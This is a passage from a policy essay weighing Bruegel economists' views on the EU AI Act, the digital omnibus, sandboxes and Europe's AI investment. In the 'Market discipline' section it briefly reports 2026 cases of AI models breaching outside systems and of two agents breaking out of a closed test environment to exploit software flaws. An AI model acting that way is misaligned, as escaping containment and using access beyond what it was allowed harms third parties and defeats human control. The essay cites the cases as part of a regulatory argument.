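These studies are evidence against the Commission's claim that EU regulation attracts investment by creating confidence. But they are a poor guide to the size of the AI Act's effect, because the GDPR applies to almost every business that handles personal data, while the strict GPAI duties apply to a few dozen models from well-funded developers.

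His examples of delayed products have the same limitation. Meta held back its most advanced models in 2024 at the request of Ireland's data protection authority, which doubted that the company could lawfully train on public social media posts. By Martens's account, disagreement among 27 national privacy authorities delayed several advanced models in the EU for nearly a year. He blamed fragmented authority, not the cost of compliance. The AI Act avoids that problem for general-purpose models by having the AI Office supervise them. The comparison works better for high-risk systems, because national authorities will supervise many of them.

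Martens's complaint about lost training data is partly about the AI Act. The right to withdraw work from AI training comes from the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive, but the Act requires developers to have a copyright policy that respects this right, even if they train their models abroad. In July 2024 Martens proposed deleting the opt-out for AI training from the directive, and in 2025 he called for a wider reading of the directive's exceptions. Either change could help developers without changing the Act's safety duties.

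### Market discipline and the sandbox

Martens relied partly on customers, rather than precaution, to discipline AI firms. He wrote that the market would punish firms for "lousy AI models" long before regulators could. His example was Google, which paused Gemini's image generation of people in February 2024 because the pictures were inaccurate. Users could see the errors themselves, and Google acted within weeks of the launch.

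Customers are much worse at punishing developers for harm to other people. Advisor Perspectives' *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026) describes several cases from the summer of 2026. A Meta model breached another company's service after Meta accidentally gave it internet access, and Anthropic disclosed three instances in which Claude got into outside systems. During security testing, two OpenAI agents broke out of a closed environment and exploited software flaws. The affected organisations had not chosen the product, so they could not protect themselves by switching to a competitor. A developer may lose customers if a case becomes known, but it bears only part of the damage and has a reason to keep quiet. This is the usual economic argument for liability or regulation, and Martens's December paper does not answer it.

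Martens's main proposal concerned regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, with some relief from the normal rules. The Commission's omnibus proposal included an EU-level sandbox run by the AI Office. Martens wanted to extend it to all AI development and deployment in the EU, so that developers could experiment "without immediately hitting regulatory constraints". He hoped it would grow into a single European regime for AI.

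That larger change has not happened, since the final omnibus left the GPAI duties unchanged. A general sandbox would need stronger safeguards than he described, because the OpenAI agents caused damage during a test. A sandbox could work well for a small firm testing a recruitment tool with a few volunteers. For the most capable models, relief from the rules would make sense only if the developer could show that the experiment would stay contained.

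### The frontier in 2026

Findings published by the AI Office in July 2026 challenge Martens's advice on industrial strategy more directly. They come from more than 100 experts in a forum on frontier AI that first met in April. According to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026), non-frontier models are "an imperfect substitute" for frontier ones. The experts named computing infrastructure and energy as the most urgent priorities for the next two years. The report is not the Commission's official position, and the forum included AI developers and investors, who stand to gain from public support.

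The experts agreed with Martens on many points. They stressed that private investment drives frontier AI and wanted Europe to remove barriers to growth capital. They also asked for legal certainty about training data under copyright and data protection law, the lack of which is his main complaint. The Commission does not mention the Act's safety duties in its summary of the barriers.

The further open models lag behind frontier models, the worse they are as a substitute. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, finds that open models have consistently caught up with frontier performance within months. A delay of a few months matters little for most office or factory work, but it matters more in cybersecurity, where an attacker may already have the better model.

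The leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, are now Chinese. Rohozinski reports in *Sovereignty by Download* that Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, briefly led one independent ranking of open-weight models in April 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led them in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). European firms can therefore build on strong models without paying an American supplier, as Martens had hoped, but they depend on Chinese companies continuing to release them. A comment published by Bruegel in October 2026, on a Chinese move to restrict foreign use of China's models, suggested that Europe might need to do more to develop its own. Under such restrictions, firms would still have the models they had already downloaded, but those models would soon fall behind.

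The EU has gone further into AI infrastructure than Martens advised in 2024. CEPS (2025), another Brussels think tank, counted €10 billion for AI factories and €20 billion, a third of it public money, for larger "gigafactories". By November 2026 the plan was for seven gigafactories at a total of about €30 billion, Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness*. Each would cost a little over €4 billion, roughly a quarter of Martens's estimate for the chips in Meta's data centre. American technology companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025, largely on AI infrastructure, according to Semafor's *Europe at risk of AI-driven irrelevance*.

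On those figures, he was right that public money would not bring Europe to parity. The gigafactories could still be useful for running models and training specialised ones, uses he supported after DeepSeek, but they would do little to provide the business outlets he thought European developers lacked.

Martens has since become more open to state support. In *Stack battles*, García-Herrero and Martens (2026) wrote that "targeted industrial policy can help close the compute gap". They also repeated his earlier advice to use open-source models and specialise in fields such as automotive AI and climate modelling. They argued that most of the economic value in AI goes to whoever controls chip design and the software platform around it, which makes a strategy based on applications look less profitable than in 2024.

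The change follows partly from a condition in his original argument. In 2024 he asked whether Europe and the United States could still count as one trustworthy market, and his case for staying below the frontier was strongest if they could. By July 2026 he was discussing Europe's exposure to American suppliers of chips and models on a Bruegel podcast, *The battle for the AI stack* (2026). The speakers considered an "Airbus for AI", in which member states would pool computing power, money and expertise. In *Stack battles*, he and García-Herrero left open whether a partial strategy could give Europe real sovereignty or would only make it less dependent.

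## Mario Mariniello's case against deregulating without evidence

Martens thought the Commission's proposals of November 2025 did too little to free AI developers, whereas Mariniello feared they would weaken people's rights for an economic gain that nobody had demonstrated. He set out his objections in Bruegel's *The European Commission's Digital Omnibus could increase risks, not growth* (2025), published on 13 November, six days before the Commission published its plans. A week later he published a longer policy brief, Bruegel's *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025), with an economic model for judging digital rules in general.

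### The warning about the omnibus

Mariniello's warning covered both the AI omnibus and the separate digital omnibus on data law. He objected to ending a registration duty in the AI Act. A provider whose system falls in a high-risk area can decide that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. The provider is then exempt from the high-risk duties but must list the system in a public EU database. Mariniello argued that the provider's judgement would be harder to check without that listing.

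In data law, Mariniello expected the Commission to remove privacy protection from some pseudonymised data (records with names and other direct identifiers replaced) and to let AI developers use sensitive data as long as they did not disclose it directly. He thought this condition offered little protection, because an algorithm can infer someone's gender from their salary or browsing history.

Mariniello's main complaint was the lack of evidence. The Commission had not carried out an impact assessment, the study of economic, social and environmental effects that normally accompanies a proposal. The Commission argued that the changes were technical and urgent. Its staff wrote a 207-page supporting document, but Mariniello found little more than a page in it on who would gain or lose from the change to the rules on pseudonymised data.

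The savings that the Commission did estimate support his complaint. According to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), the Commission expected that ending registration would save €100 per company, or €148,500 a year in total. Even a small benefit from public oversight would outweigh that saving. The Commission also counted savings of €222.75 million a year from no longer requiring companies to teach their staff about AI, without subtracting what governments would spend on training instead.

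Mariniello also suspected that large American technology firms would benefit most, because they already have a strong hold on European users. European firms could then fall further behind even if they improved. He gave no estimate. His prediction is more convincing for wider access to data, which helps firms with the computing power and customers to exploit it, than for reduced paperwork. Less paperwork should help small firms more, since compliance staff cost them about 1.8% of turnover, against 0.4% for large firms, according to the European Investment Bank's *EIB Investment Survey 2025* (2025). Mariniello welcomed simpler documentation and lower fines for smaller companies.

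### Productivity and "digital fairness"

Mariniello published an earlier version of his model in June 2025, in *Efficiency and Distributive Goals in the EU Tech Regulatory Strategy*. The model's only policy tool is regulation, which produces productivity and "digital fairness". Productivity means the growth that remains after accounting for extra labour and capital. Digital fairness includes privacy, online safety, cybersecurity, consumer protection and ethical standards for AI.

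A reform has an efficiency effect if it raises the sum of productivity and fairness. It has a distributive effect if either of them falls. The same reform can do both, as these invented numbers illustrate:

| | Productivity | Fairness | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A single form for reporting incidents | 55 | 50 | 105 |
| Wider use of sensitive data | 58 | 45 | 103 |

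The reporting form and wider use of sensitive data both raise total value, but wider use of sensitive data also takes some protection away from people. Mariniello objects that the Commission presents all its reforms as if, like the reporting form, they took no protection away.

Better design can improve both productivity and fairness until an economy reaches what economists call its production frontier, the best combinations of the two it can achieve. At that point, more of one means less of the other, and the right choice depends on what people want.

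Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the choice on the frontier is between 70 points of productivity with 50 of fairness, and 60 points of each. An American voter who counts productivity double scores them at 190 and 180, so prefers the first. A European voter who counts fairness double scores them at 170 and 180, so prefers the second. Europe is then less productive than America even though its rules contain no waste.

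Mariniello supports this assumption about voters with studies that found Germans value digital privacy more than Americans do. The studies make the assumption reasonable for privacy, but they are narrow evidence for what all Europeans want from AI rules.

Mariniello applied the model to Mario Draghi's claim that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20% for EU firms compared with American ones. He replied that the increase is deliberate, because the law requires firms to process only the data they need. That is a fair objection to treating the whole 20% as waste, but some of it may still be, since he also says that national authorities enforce the GDPR inconsistently.

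### Rules that share out value and rules that change technology

Mariniello divides distributive effects into "mitigating" and "steering" ones. A mitigating rule moves value between groups but leaves business models largely as they are. His example is the ban on large platforms favouring their own services, a rule that benefits their rivals. A steering rule encourages a different kind of technology. He cites research showing that the GDPR pushed start-ups in data-intensive fields towards software that protects privacy.

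Mariniello thinks regulation steers technology best early, before an economy is built around one technology. It might also help Europe develop products in which no foreign country has a lead, such as systems that process data on or near a user's device instead of in a distant cloud. He admits that few firms have adopted such systems so far, so it is uncertain how much regulation can achieve without other support.

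### His evidence that protection has a price

Mariniello examined the impact assessments for 14 major digital proposals since 2019, including the AI Act. None mentioned possible harm to growth, and many predicted gains in competitiveness. The Commission thus promised that new rules would not hurt growth, and later promised that relaxing them would not hurt protection. Mariniello finds neither promise fully convincing. His count shows what the Commission was willing to acknowledge, but it can't measure the laws' actual economic effects.

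As evidence of an actual cost, Mariniello cites a study by von Zahn, Feuerriegel and Kuehl, which found that removing gender bias from e-commerce predictions raised costs by 8% to 10%. A shop that cannot use gender to predict customers' behaviour loses a way to increase its profits. But predicting what shoppers will buy is not normally a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the figure is a poor guide to what the Act's rules on bias will cost.

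Mariniello also concedes that the EU sometimes regulates unnecessarily. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, but developers already compete on accuracy, so he thinks the need for this rule is "not obvious". He may be conceding too much. An employer may be satisfied with a recruitment tool that is right on average but often wrong about a small group of applicants. Competition rewards developers for satisfying the employer, even when the tool's mistakes harm applicants.

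### Two problems with the model

Adding productivity to fairness requires a common unit, and Mariniello doesn't provide one. If each point of fairness counts double in the first table, wider use of sensitive data lowers the total from 150 to 148 instead of raising it. The reporting form is still an improvement because it reduces neither productivity nor fairness. But whether many other reforms are "efficient" depends on the preferences that Mariniello says differ between Europeans and Americans.

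Mariniello wants the European Commission to publish separate indicators, such as compliance costs, the exposure of personal data to abuse, and shifts in revenue between large and small firms. Politicians could then argue openly about whether a gain was worth the loss.

The model also leaves out time. It compares one set of rules with another, but firms may have to invest before they know what a rule requires. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, gives the example of investors who pay to design a product that they expect to fall outside the high-risk category. If the Commission later adds that use to the category, their investment may no longer make sense. That possibility will deter some investors even if the Commission never adds the use.

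The European Parliament and Council acknowledged that the late standards, which forced the postponement of the high-risk duties, had already made compliance more burdensome than expected. A fuller model would therefore count regulatory uncertainty, one of Martens's main concerns, separately from the cost of protection.

### What firms say holds back investment

In his warning, Mariniello wrote that companies see uncertainty, skills shortages, access to finance and national fragmentation as bigger barriers to investment than EU regulation. His policy brief cites the European Investment Bank's *EIB Investment Survey 2024* (2024), which covers about 13,000 European firms. The table compares its results with the following year's.

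| Obstacle to investment | Major obstacle, EU firms, 2024 | Major or minor obstacle, EU firms, 2025 | Major or minor obstacle, US firms, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability of skilled staff | 51% | 79% | 81% |
| Energy costs | 46% | 75% | 62% |
| Uncertainty about the future | 44% | 83% | 68% |
| Business regulation | 32% | 69% | 59% |
| Availability of finance | 17% | 45% | 29% |

The survey supports Mariniello on uncertainty and skills, but firms name finance much less often than regulation. The bank did not include national fragmentation in its list of obstacles, but in answer to a separate question in 2024, 60% of exporters said their main product faced different rules in different EU countries. That is also a regulatory problem, although common EU rules could reduce it.

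Comparing Europe with the United States supports Mariniello's case on finance. European firms were 16 percentage points more likely than US firms to call finance an obstacle. The difference was slightly smaller for uncertainty and energy, and 10 points for business regulation. Skills shortages were about equally common in both places, so they do little to explain why Europe is behind.

The bank surveyed firms across the economy about all business regulation, including national laws, so the results can't show how much the AI Act, or digital law in general, matters to an AI company. Some firms worried about "uncertainty about the future" may also have been thinking about future rules. The results are still good evidence that regulation is only one of several barriers.

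### Whether Europe fell behind before it regulated

In the FII Institute's *Politics Is Local, But AI Is Everywhere* (2026), two lawyers wrote, without giving a reference, that Bruegel had cited a decline in European research and development that was "decades in the making". The closest match is Mariniello's comment for Bruegel, *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (March 2026).

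Mariniello reports that Europe's share of global spending on high-tech research and development fell from 22% in 2003 to 18% ten years later, while the American share fell from 55% to 53%. He explains that Europe had concentrated on mid-tech industries such as cars. The AI Act cannot have caused a gap that existed 20 years before it. His argument about privacy law is less convincing, because he dates that law from 2018, but the GDPR replaced an EU data protection directive from 1995.

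New rules could also make an old weakness worse. The two lawyers asked whether it was wise to add regulation when research was already struggling, and Mariniello's figures are not evidence either way.

He also pointed to China, where companies may train chatbots only on information the government has approved. The best Chinese models were still only about two months behind American ones, according to an estimate he cited. This shows that a country can have both strict rules and strong AI developers. But industrial electricity in China cost less than half as much as in Europe in 2024, and private investors put $119 billion into Chinese AI companies from 2013 to 2024, compared with about $50 billion in the EU. The comparison supports his view that money and energy matter a great deal, but it doesn't show how much investment European rules deter.

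### How far the argument reaches general-purpose models

Mariniello writes mainly about data law and high-risk systems, but his point about who benefits also applies to the duties for GPAI models. Tech Policy Press' *Can the EU's Dual Strategy of Regulation and Investment Redefine AI Leadership* argues that weakening the Code of Practice for systemic-risk models would help large American companies almost exclusively. Epoch AI's count of models above the threshold supports this, since most of those models were American.

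Mariniello's test for a good rule is whether it corrects a problem the market will not fix in a reasonable time. The systemic-risk duties pass this test more easily than the accuracy rule, because the victims of a cyberattack are often not the developer's customers.

Mariniello's demand for evidence also poses a problem for supporters of the GPAI rules. The Commission's impact assessment accompanied the 2021 draft, before lawmakers added those rules, so it could not have measured their costs or benefits. By his standard, the Commission should study the rules before anyone tightens or relaxes them.

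### What Parliament and Council kept

The European Parliament approved the AI omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The final law avoided one outcome Mariniello had warned about. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that providers must still register systems they judge not to be high-risk, but with less information. They must also document their reasoning, which national authorities can ask to see.

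The result on sensitive data is more mixed. Companies may use it to find and correct bias only when this is "strictly necessary" and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They may not share the data and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. But the permission used to cover only providers of high-risk systems, and the European Parliament and Council extended it to organisations that use those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

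This change is hard to place in Mariniello's model, where privacy and fair treatment both count as digital fairness. A developer may need to know people's ethnicity or religion to check whether a system discriminates against them, so people give up some privacy and may get fairer treatment in return.

The AI omnibus did not settle his larger worries about pseudonymised data and the use of sensitive data to develop AI. The proposed changes to the rules on both are part of the digital omnibus, on which negotiations had not started by the end of March 2026, according to the Jacques Delors Centre.

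### Regulation and adoption instead of a race

Mariniello set out his alternative in Bruegel's *Europe's artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (February 2026). He argued that a developer's nationality matters less than the rules it follows, since a European company can also build a biased model. He therefore wanted the EU to enforce its law evenly, perhaps through a body independent of the Commission, and to avoid "buy European" rules.

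He also thought that leading the race to build models would bring only a temporary advantage, because computing becomes more efficient and competitors can train their own models on a leader's outputs. In his view, Europe should put more effort into using AI well, by adapting small models to particular businesses' needs and encouraging uses that support workers instead of replacing them. He would limit public investment in computing to what the economy needs to keep running if foreign supply fails.

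The European Investment Bank's figures support the emphasis on better use. In 2025, about 37% of EU firms used generative AI, almost the same share as in the United States. But 81% of American firms that used AI applied it in at least two areas of their business, compared with 55% of European ones.

Mariniello's plan depends on foreign developers still selling their best products in Europe, and strict rules may discourage some of them. The lawyers writing for the FII Institute cite a survey in which nearly 60% of developers in the EU and the United Kingdom reported delayed launches. They add that OpenEvidence, an American medical AI service, withdrew from both markets because of regulatory risk. The AI Act does not apply in the United Kingdom, so it cannot be the only cause. But if more developers hold back their products, European firms will have fewer good models to adopt.
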